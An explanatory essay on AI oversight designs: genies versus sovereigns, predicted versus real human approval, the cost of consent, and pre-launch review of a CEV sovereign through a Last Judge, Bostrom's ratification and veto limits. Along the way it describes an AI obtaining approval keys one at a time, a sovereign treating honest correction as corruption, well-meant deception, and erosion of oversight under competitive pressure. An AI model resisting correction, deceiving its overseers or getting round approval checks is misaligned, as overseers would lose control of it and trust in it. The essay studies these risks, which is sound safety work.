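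A reasonable prediction can also be wrong. Christiano argues that predictions could replace most of a safe genie's consultations, partly because only obviously bad predictions would cause new catastrophes if people behave sensibly. Yudkowsky (2015) replies with an example of ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The mistake is obvious to the person, but the AI's guess was sensible given its evidence. Yudkowsky considers the possibility of such mistakes the reason to keep people involved.

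Yudkowsky's other example is a remark that a person would make in only one round of commands out of 100. An AI that always predicts her most likely answer will leave the remark out every time. If each round has an independent 1% chance of producing it, the probability that a real person would make it at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Yudkowsky expects Christiano to reply that a good predictor would detect when the remark was overdue. But its absence may only become gradually less plausible, without ever reaching a round where it is an obvious error.

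One remedy is to ask about unlikely objections too. Christiano thinks a classifier could identify most of the instructions a person would strongly object to if it flagged anything with even a 1% chance of such an objection. That would work in this example, but the system would flag all 100 rounds to find about one objection, so it would consult her as often as an ordinary genie does.

People may also answer differently when the system rarely consults them. Someone who has approved 99 steps remembers them when she judges the hundredth. If the system predicted those 99 answers instead of asking her, she judges the last step without that experience, and her answer may be worse than the one she would have given a genie.

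Asking a real person at random intervals, as Christiano suggests, helps people measure how accurate the predictions are but rarely catches a particular mistake. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and predicts 99.9% of the answers correctly makes about 365 wrong predictions a year. If it asks about a random 1% of its decisions, the questions would reveal three or four of those errors.

### Whether a bad prediction would be catastrophic

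Christiano accepts that agents will make wrong predictions about people, but he does not expect this to be disastrous. In his essay on act-based agents, he argues that an agent with even a vague understanding of humans can predict that they would not approve of being killed. He compares the right interpretation of human preferences to a point in a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask questions and avoid manipulating its user, and people can then correct it.

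Yudkowsky objects that a predictor might learn a general rule, such as that people approve of whatever best serves their values, but get the values slightly wrong. The rule could then lead it to choose an act that kills its users. Christiano answers that it would be comically bad to predict that users would approve of such an act, and that a competent predictor should notice this or at least be uncertain. In a comment on the same essay, Carey agrees with Christiano about actions similar to those people normally take, but says that an agent that searches for the best-scoring action may find a strange one for which its predictions fail.

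This disagreement may be hard to settle by experiment. In another discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky worries about whether anyone could test it before mistakes become critical. An office agent might correctly predict the head of IT's answers for years, but if most of them were about ordinary files, that record would be little evidence of how the agent would handle a plan unlike any she had seen.

However, a person can't approve every decision a system makes. Byrnes points out that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that an AI doing important work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. People may also be unable to interpret the AI's plans. Some learned substitute for the person would therefore have to make most of the judgments. The system could still ask for confirmation before a few consequential acts. For example, it could rely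 on predicted approval while it thinks, and wait for a real answer before it deletes anything.

### The case for genies

If only the available precautions mattered, Bostrom writes, an oracle would be safer than a genie and a genie safer than a sovereign.

Yudkowsky argues for task-directed AI, Arbital's term for genies, partly because its builders would have less to explain to it. Describing a safe cure for cancer is already hard, but a sovereign might need a complete account of what is good. A genie also needs only enough power for its tasks, so its builders could try to limit its abilities, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could.

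He gives the example of a cautious genie that could make a burrito with few side effects even if it could not predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. Its users give it one request at a time and look at the results before making the next, so they can also correct some errors that a forecast missed.

Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build and verify than a genie. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify, and going from a genie to a sovereign might add only 1% to the work. Even on the hopeful view, the Arbital entry describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

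He still advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, because they are then more likely to draw up a full list of problems and can check which ones a genie avoids. If they start with genies, they may dismiss a problem too early.

### The case for sovereigns

A genie gives great power to whoever commands it. Arbital's entry calls the resulting temptation moral hazard and treats it as the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AI. A genie's users face this temptation for as long as they use it, whereas a sovereign's makers face it mainly during development.

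Builders could design a sovereign to give no person or group special influence, and to resist attempts to change its purpose. Bostrom suggests that its goal could be abstract, such as doing whatever is most fair and morally right, and the system would have to work out what that is. Nobody would know beforehand exactly what the goal required. He compares this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rival groups might find it easier to agree on such a system than on one that a single group commands.

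Confirmation offers no protection when the person approving the command is the source of the danger. A dictator who orders a massacre would approve an accurate preview of it, and the preview might help him correct the plan. In a comment on *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff argues that this danger is a reason to give an AI some autonomy, including the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

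Requiring several approvers would make abuse harder. Another commenter compares this to a nuclear launch that needs several people to act together, but warns that a capable AI might get the keys from them one at a time.

A sovereign that asks before every act keeps part of its advantage over a genie, because its approver can block proposals but cannot order new ones. She can't make it carry out a massacre, for example, if it would never propose one. But she can still influence what it does. If the sovereign has ten equally good ways to spend a budget and one would enrich her brother, she could get that one by refusing the other nine. The builders could limit this by requiring her to give reasons or by letting someone else review her refusals. A sovereign that asks is therefore close to a genie when the concern is a faulty machine, but much less so when it is a corrupt user.

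The resistance that protects a sovereign from corrupt people could also stop honest people from correcting it. If its builders gave it the wrong idea of fairness, it might treat their correction as an attempt at corruption. Whether a sovereign is safer than a genie therefore depends largely on which is more likely to be wrong, the sovereign's goal or the people commanding the genie, and on how well others could contain the damage.

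Bostrom raises another objection to some genies and oracles. A machine designed to care especially about obeying commands or limiting its impact ranks outcomes somewhat differently from the people who built it. Careful builders may keep the difference harmless, but he suggests it might be wiser not to introduce any conflict between the machine's preferences and theirs. He notes that the objection applies equally to a sovereign whose goals don't quite match people's.

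### What it costs to wait for consent

Confirmation requires someone to be available. Grace points out in her reading-group notes that this might be manageable at first, if each system needed little attention and AI had left many people free to give it. As systems multiplied, human attention could limit how many of them anyone could use. How much confirmation slows an AI down depends on what needs consent. A daily check might add almost no delay, but requiring a person to understand every decision about how the AI used its own resources would slow it down enormously.

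As machines get faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. The table shows how long 100 tasks would take if an agent did one task at a time and an approver took ten minutes to answer each request.

| Time per task | No requests | One request | A request for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 110 minutes | 1,100 minutes |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1,010 minutes |

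A single request adds 10% to the slower agent's time but doubles the faster agent's. An agent could do other work while it waits, which would reduce the delay but not the approver's workload.

Christiano expects the workload to increase much faster when the approver needs help from other AI systems. If a decision requires advice from five genies, each genie may in turn need human decisions. With five consultations at each of three further levels, one decision becomes 156 (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). A fourth level brings the total to 781. He thinks insisting on actual instructions could therefore leave a genie at a huge disadvantage while adding little safety.

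Christiano's act-based agents would avoid much of this work, but they have only as much foresight as their users, because they don't take actions whose benefits people can't understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that considers an idea from an unfamiliar branch of physics. A learned imitation of its present supervisor can't judge the idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the words mean. Christiano hopes that users could keep up with the help of other AI systems, even if they took days to evaluate a choice that an AI made in seconds. He proposes this arrangement only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

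Grace also worries that overseen systems might lose to more autonomous ones even if the burden of obtaining consent is small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, especially when oversight is meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose 100 companies drop confirmation, and each then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year. The chance that none of them has a disaster within five years is about 61%. During that time, they would all work faster than their cautious rivals, and their safety records would look just as good.

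Such pressure could turn genies into something like sovereigns without anyone deciding to build a sovereign. Anthropic's records of Claude Code already show experienced users turning on automatic approval more often. A company might first stop confirming small changes, then let the agent predict whether someone would approve larger ones, and finally replace separate commands with a standing instruction. Each step might save time and cause no visible trouble. The company could detect the shift by tracking how many consequential actions the agent takes for each real approval, and how long it can run before someone has to let it continue.

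## Reviewing a sovereign before it is launched

The head of IT can refuse the storage agent's next request if the last one turned out badly. People who build a sovereign to act for all of humanity may get to decide only once, when they choose whether to start it. The best-known proposals for previewing the outcome of that decision concern a sovereign that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

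### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew the facts, had thought for longer, and were more like the person he wishes he were.

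The sovereign would work this out for everyone alive, allowing for how people would influence one another as they matured, and act only where the results agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that people might nearly all object to being turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings. The sovereign would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but leave pizza toppings alone. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. The sovereign would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

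Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to their present self. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. At a long distance, a person would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. This makes review difficult, because people today would have to judge a future based partly on wishes they might not understand.

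The sovereign would replace itself or shut down if humanity's extrapolated volition preferred a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. Its builders therefore wouldn't need to settle permanently what is good, but without a forecast they also wouldn't know what they were launching.

Some researchers doubt that there is a shared answer to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI must help people discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the proposal as a forerunner of its own approach, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and says the system should then fail visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer. A reviewer could also check whether the system has forced an answer.

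### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might look at a forecast of the outcome before they launch the sovereign, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at it for them. The judge would be someone tolerant and broad-minded who returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

His main worry is that this lets people in the past veto the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Most abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but even they would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, because moral progress means giving up some of their beliefs.

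If he is right, the judge can learn very little from her horror, since she would feel it at both good and bad futures. She would have to distinguish strange futures from ruined ones, which would sometimes be hard. In one of his examples, the sovereign lets infants develop into minds that never become human adults. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut the system down. He admits that he would get some such questions wrong.

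Refusing to look at the forecast is also dangerous. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such a sovereign. Looking at the forecast might lead them to reject a good future because it has no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in their code could turn their world into paperclips.

Limiting the judge to one bit is a compromise, because she can prevent the paperclips but can't tell the programmers to add more battles. Arbital suggests that no other information should reach them after a refusal, and mentions putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0. It also warns that looking at the forecast could be harmful, since a simulated future might contain things that take control of a viewer's mind.

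Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Under this rule, before the launch the programmers may abandon the project, vote on it, or leave the decision to a Last Judge. They may not adjust a running system to get the future they prefer, because that would amount to taking over the world.

Yudkowsky keeps to this rule even when it is uncomfortable. He considers it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to deprive the other 20% of their say. One questioner wanted a guarantee against such results, but Yudkowsky would not write a bill of rights into the system, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The only remaining protection against a cruel majority is the Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory requires.

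*Position* (2026) argues for a firmer limit, with honesty as one of a few fixed constraints that hold whatever people's extrapolated wishes are. Without such a constraint, a sovereign of this kind would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception. A builder who doesn't want to add fixed constraints could still ask the judge to check for deception, which she may find easier than deciding whether a whole civilisation is good.

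In 2004, Yudkowsky was unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary. He expected a finished theory of safe AI to determine what checks a launch required, and he warned that a judge would be difficult to set up safely.

### Bostrom's ratification procedure

Bostrom describes how such a review, which he calls ratification, might work (pp. 225–227). The builders first make an oracle, a separate AI that answers questions. They give it the sovereign's code, and it forecasts the consequences of running that code. If the forecast shows a ruined future, they scrap the code and try something else.

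The oracle also gives the reviewer ways to explore the forecast:

- pictures of the future
- statistics on how many sentient beings exist at different times, with their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being
- detailed biographies of a few people, chosen at random
- features that the reviewer didn't think to ask about but would consider relevant once she saw them

Biographies and well-being statistics would catch different errors. Suppose the future has a trillion people and one in a million, or a million people in all, lives in misery. A reviewer who read 100 biographies would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting one of them. Their misery would hardly change the average level of well-being, but the lowest level would reveal it. But a biography might show that people who score highly for well-being spend their lives doing nothing the reviewer would recognise as worthwhile.

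The reviewer needs to see outcomes because a goal can look reasonable and still lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI whose score rises whenever a restaurant prepares more meals or its customers are more satisfied. The AI gets the highest score physically possible by preparing as many meals as it can and sacrificing satisfaction completely. A reviewer who checked only whether the scoring rule rewarded both things would approve it, but a forecast that included customer satisfaction would expose the problem.

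Because a separate oracle makes the forecast before the sovereign is started, the sovereign can't distort the forecast to get approval. But the oracle has to be honest, and Bostrom assumes for the sake of the example that its builders have avoided the dangers of a superintelligent oracle. A team that could do this would already have solved much of the problem of building a safe superintelligence.

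Bostrom sees three drawbacks even if the oracle works. One is that its forecast could restart arguments the proposal was supposed to settle. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association who both accept humanity's extrapolated volition, because each is sure that wiser people would come to share their views. A forecast would show that at least one of them was wrong, and that person would have a reason to oppose the launch.

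The project's sponsors might also lose their resolve if the sovereign's goal were to do whatever is morally right and the forecast showed every sacrifice that morality required. Finally, people who could reject any future they disliked might end up with one that suited their present tastes too closely, with no surprises and little room to grow.

He still concludes that it would be prudent to use a preview if one is available. He would let the reviewer veto the result but not adjust its details, and the whole project would end after a few vetoes. He thinks avoiding catastrophe matters much more than perfecting the result, since a superintelligence with sound foundations could gradually correct its smaller faults.

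The first two drawbacks depend on who sees the forecast. If only one judge saw it and she never described it, the rival groups and the sponsors would learn only that she had approved the launch. But they would have to trust her, and no one could check her reasons.

### How much a few vetoes can steer

A person who can veto one design after another gains some control over the future, even if she never says what she wants. Information theory limits this control to log₂(n) bits for a choice among n designs, which is one bit for two designs and two bits for four.

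Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which gives them at most log₂(3), or 1.6 bits of influence over which design runs. Sixteen tries would give them log₂(16), or 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. (These figures don't count the choice to launch nothing. Including it raises the limit for three tries to exactly 2 bits.)

Suppose the judge secretly wants her own religion to dominate, and one acceptable design in eight would lead to this. Her chance of finding a design that suits her is 33% if she has three to choose from and 88% if she has sixteen. With enough vetoes, she can get nearly the same result as if she controlled the outcome directly.

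Limiting the vetoes can also affect the chance of launching a flawed design. Suppose 70% of designs are flawed, and the review passes 10% of flawed designs and 95% of sound ones. Each submission then has three possible results:

launch a flawed design = 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%

launch a sound design = 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

refuse = 64.5%

If the designs are independent, the chance of launching a flawed one within n tries is

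0.07 × (1 + 0.645 + 0.645² + … + 0.645ⁿ⁻¹)

The team stops as soon as one design passes, which gives these results.

| Tries allowed | Launches a flawed design | Launches a sound design | Launches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 59% | 27% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Compared with allowing one try, allowing three roughly doubles the chance of launching a flawed design, and setting no limit nearly triples it. The chance of launching a sound design rises in the same proportion. In every row, about 20% of the designs that pass are flawed, so limiting the number of tries makes a launch less likely but doesn't make a launched design any more likely to be sound.

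If launching nothing counts as 0, a sound sovereign as a gain of 1, and a flawed one as a loss of L, each submission is worth 0.285 − 0.07L on average. The team should therefore keep submitting designs until one passes if L is below about 4, and submit none if L is above that. A limit of three submissions is never the best choice in this model, so a limit can only be justified by something the model leaves out.

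One assumption of the model is that earlier refusals reveal nothing about the next design. Arbital warns that if a team needed a dozen tries to pass review, something would be badly wrong with its method of producing designs. The design that finally passed would probably still have flaws, and would have passed because they were hidden.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a team is equally likely to be good or bad. A good team produces flawed designs half the time and a bad team 90% of the time, so the average is still 70%. If the first design passes, it has a 20% chance of being flawed, as before. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has a 29% chance of being flawed, because the failures make it more likely that the team is bad. If the first eleven fail and the twelfth passes, the chance is 48%. A few vetoes are useful, but after several the team should question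 its whole approach. Yudkowsky gives much the same advice after only one failure.

The flaws could also become harder to see if the judge explains why she refused. The programmers can then fix the problem she saw, or change the design just enough that she no longer sees it. They might do the second by accident, especially if they don't understand what caused the problem. A bare "no" makes it harder for them to fit the design to the judge, but also harder to fix an honest mistake.

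Improving the review does more for safety than reducing the number of tries. If the review passed 1% of flawed designs instead of 10%, only about 2.4% of launched designs would be flawed, no matter how many tries the team had.

### What carries over from genies

Like the storage agent's approver, a sovereign's reviewer has a forecast and a gate. The gate may be simpler because the sovereign isn't running yet and can't look for a way around it, although the builders would still have to secure the sovereign's code and keep the oracle contained. Approval fatigue should also be less of a problem, because a judge with only three decisions to make could spend months on each.

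But the judge can't start with something small. Deleting some logs, which the head of IT approves, affects one company and a few kinds of records, whereas the judge has to approve everything the sovereign will ever do, including its choice of a successor. Like the genie's ten-year command, this is far too much for any preview to describe in detail.

The judge also can't learn from earlier approvals, because she has never seen one of the oracle's century-long forecasts come true or fail. The head of IT, after a year of working with the storage agent, knows that its forecasts of savings are usually right and that it tends to overlook the auditors. The builders could test the judge by showing her forecasts for designs that contain deliberate errors, much as a company can plant harmful requests to test its approvers. But they could only plant errors they had thought of, so they still wouldn't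 know how many others she would miss.

Finally, the judge may have no later chance to refuse. If the head of IT approves a bad archive move, she can still reject the next stage. But a sovereign that resists interference to protect against corrupt people might also ignore a judge who notices a mistake a week after launch.

### Reviewing the sovereign more than once

Continuing review would restore some of what the judge has lost. In Yudkowsky's design, a young AI that finds people's wishes too uncertain or contradictory to extrapolate leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Its builders could therefore examine the hard cases one at a time while it was still developing.

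They could also launch the sovereign in stages. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to provide emergency help for civilisation and leave most decisions to them. The first stage might last a year and cover only this emergency help. The sovereign would then stop unless the judge renewed her approval. She could compare the year's results with the forecast, and a large error would give her good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

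A successful first year would tell the judge less, because a design that went wrong only when it began to rewrite itself could do very well until then. She would also find it harder to refuse approval as time passed. If the sovereign was running hospitals and food supplies by the end of the year, she might renew her approval because no one could replace the sovereign quickly. The builders would have to keep other systems ready to take over, which would be expensive and might seem wasteful while everything was going well.

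Repeated review also gives the judge more influence. Suppose she holds a review every year for 30 years. If each "no" blocks one plan and the sovereign then continues with another, her answers can form 2³⁰ sequences, or about a billion, which could give her up to 30 bits of influence over the future. But if a "no" shuts the sovereign down for good, she can only stop it in one of the 30 years or never. Those 31 possible results give her about 5 bits. Repeated review could therefore follow Yudkowsky's rule fairly closely if the judge had only an off switch.

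This calculation leaves out threats. A judge who can end the sovereign every January could demand favours in December, and a sovereign that expected to do much good might grant them. Yudkowsky thinks there must come a time when someone makes the last decision and the programmers have no further special role. Ending the reviews removes the opportunity for this blackmail, but also the chance to correct a mistake that appears later. Builders could perhaps shift the power gradually from one judge to a larger public body, though this would help only if that body was harder to corrupt.

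Arbital advises against making this sovereign anyone's first advanced AI. It suggests starting with a genie for limited tasks that could remove the immediate danger from other projects. People could agree in advance that their second AI would carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. By the time they built it, they might have years of the genie's previews to compare with what happened. The comparison could reveal what the forecaster tends to miss, though it would not show that a forecast for the next thousand years was right.

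### When the judge shares the mistake

An ordinary judge might reject a good future because she doesn't understand it. One possible answer is to extrapolate her as well, and give the off switch to the person she would be if she knew more and thought better. Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that this improved judge could have the same fault as the sovereign she is supposed to check.

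Builders need one procedure to extrapolate humanity and another to extrapolate the judge. Both rest on assumptions about what a human mind is and what it means to improve one. If the same people write both procedures, they may make the same mistake in both without noticing.

Cederborg imagines builders who want to extrapolate a man called Steve. Because of a wrong assumption about minds, the procedure picks out something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't really Steve. The result is very intelligent and understands exactly what went wrong. It also knows that it did not come from a human, so it is reluctant to block anything humans have started. It dislikes the sovereign's goal but approves the launch.

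Giving the real Steve a second veto might not help. He joined the project because he saw nothing wrong with its goal, so Cederborg expects him to approve too. The sovereign won't object either, because the faulty definitions determine its goal. It could understand the mistake perfectly and still have no reason to correct it.

The builders can make this problem worse if they require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced her, which seems like a sensible safeguard. If the procedure has a flaw, a judge who notices it will disapprove and fail the requirement, so the requirement selects judges who can't see the flaw. The sovereign's goal may contain the same flaw.

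An example from the same field suggests that Cederborg's worry is realistic. Bostrom had suggested settling moral disagreements through a kind of imaginary parliament, and one version of the sovereign would use this to combine people's wishes. In the original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a random one becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. For the other delegates, failing to agree is worth about

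0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The other 99% would do better to give the 1% control of everything in return for a promise not to hurt anyone, because that outcome is worth 0 to them. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to build this sovereign.

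The same example also supports what seems the strongest reply to Cederborg. People can often recognise a terrible outcome even if they saw nothing wrong with the rule that led to it. Steve might read the parliament's rules and find them fair. If a forecast then showed him a tiny group of fanatics in control of the world, he could reject the launch without any theory of extrapolation. Cederborg infers that Steve would approve the launch because he approved the goal, but the forecast would give Steve evidence he didn't have when he joined.

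Adding an unextrapolated judge to an extrapolated one could therefore help. Suppose 40% of flawed designs contain a mistake that the extrapolated judge shares, and she misses all of these and 10% of the others. She then passes 46% of flawed designs. If 70% of designs are flawed, the chance of launching a flawed one on the first try is 32%, far above the 7% in the earlier example but less than half the 70% without any review. If an unextrapolated judge independently catches half of the flawed designs she misses, the chance falls to 16%.

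This reply works only if the forecast is honest and the harm is something an ordinary person would recognise. It also brings back the past's veto, since a good future might horrify Steve just as much. He could reduce that risk by vetoing only obvious disasters, such as mass suffering or a small group's permanent rule over everyone else, and leaving subtler judgments to the extrapolated judge.

Cederborg does not oppose having a Last Judge. He compares her to a seatbelt, which helps a careful driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. She could catch failures of implementation, where the builders chose a reasonable goal but wrote the wrong code. But he warns that if she catches all of these failures and can't see that the goal is bad, she may help the builders achieve an outcome worse than the failures would have been. He therefore argues that having a Last Judge does not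 make it less urgent to work out which goal to give the system.

Builders could also stop trusting the judge. Cederborg imagines a sensible team that faces a dangerous rival and concludes, after several refusals, that its judge must be broken. Suppose the team starts with a 10% estimate that the judge is broken, and that a broken judge would refuse everything. In the earlier example, a working judge refuses three designs in a row 27% of the time, so after three refusals the team should raise its estimate to 29%. The judge is probably working, but a frightened team might disable her anyway, so the gate would have to be outside the team's control.

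### Who should hold the veto

The programmers understand the design best, but they have worked for years to launch it and may find reasons to approve it. They are also best placed to submit slightly different designs until one favours them. An outside judge would have less at stake, though she would need their help to understand what she was reviewing.

A panel makes it harder for one person to abuse the veto. Suppose five judges each pass 10% of flawed designs and 95% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any one judge can stop a launch, the panel passes 1 flawed design in 100,000 but also rejects 23% of sound ones. If a majority decides, it passes about 0.9% of flawed designs and 99.9% of sound ones. Under either rule, the panel passes far fewer flawed designs than a single judge would, but real judges would see the same forecast and share many beliefs, so their mistakes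 would often coincide.

The choice of panel members also matters. If the Taliban and the Humanists each had a representative with a veto, each would be tempted to reject any future in which the other side's view had won, and the panel might never approve anything. A majority vote would avoid the deadlock by letting the larger faction choose. It might be better to pick judges for their willingness to accept outcomes they dislike, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in a Last Judge.

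Arbital proposes having an extrapolated volition, rather than any living person, do the review. The concern is that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, might vote to let themselves own and hurt artificial beings. To guard against this, the system would extrapolate everyone's volition and then, separately, that of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. The contributors' extrapolated volition could only accept or reject the result for everyone. If the result were rejected, the system would try once more, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the second result were also rejected, the system would shut down.

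This scheme allows only two designs, so the contributors have at most one bit of influence over which one runs. No living person sees the future, so nobody is tempted to tinker with it and rival groups have no verdict to fight over. Cederborg's objection fully applies, because the same kind of extrapolation produces both the sovereign's goal and its judge.

Giving only contributors a veto is controversial too. Arbital defends this on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. But everyone else bears the risk of the launch without having a veto. A commenter on the entry raises the opposite concern, that a sovereign giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and might give them a reason to oppose it. A contributors' veto would return a little of that influence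 to some of them.

Yudkowsky writes that vetoing a sovereign before launch leaves humanity no worse off than before, which is true only if nobody else is about to launch something worse. If a rival's unreviewed design has a 70% chance of being flawed, even a third attempt with a 29% chance of being flawed looks attractive. Under Arbital's proposal, the contributors' extrapolated volition would ignore such comparisons, and the verdict would be based only on whether the outcome is too horrible to allow. That would stop the judge from approving a terrible future because another might be worse, but it could also lead her to refuse an imperfect sovereign just before the rival launched a disastrous one.
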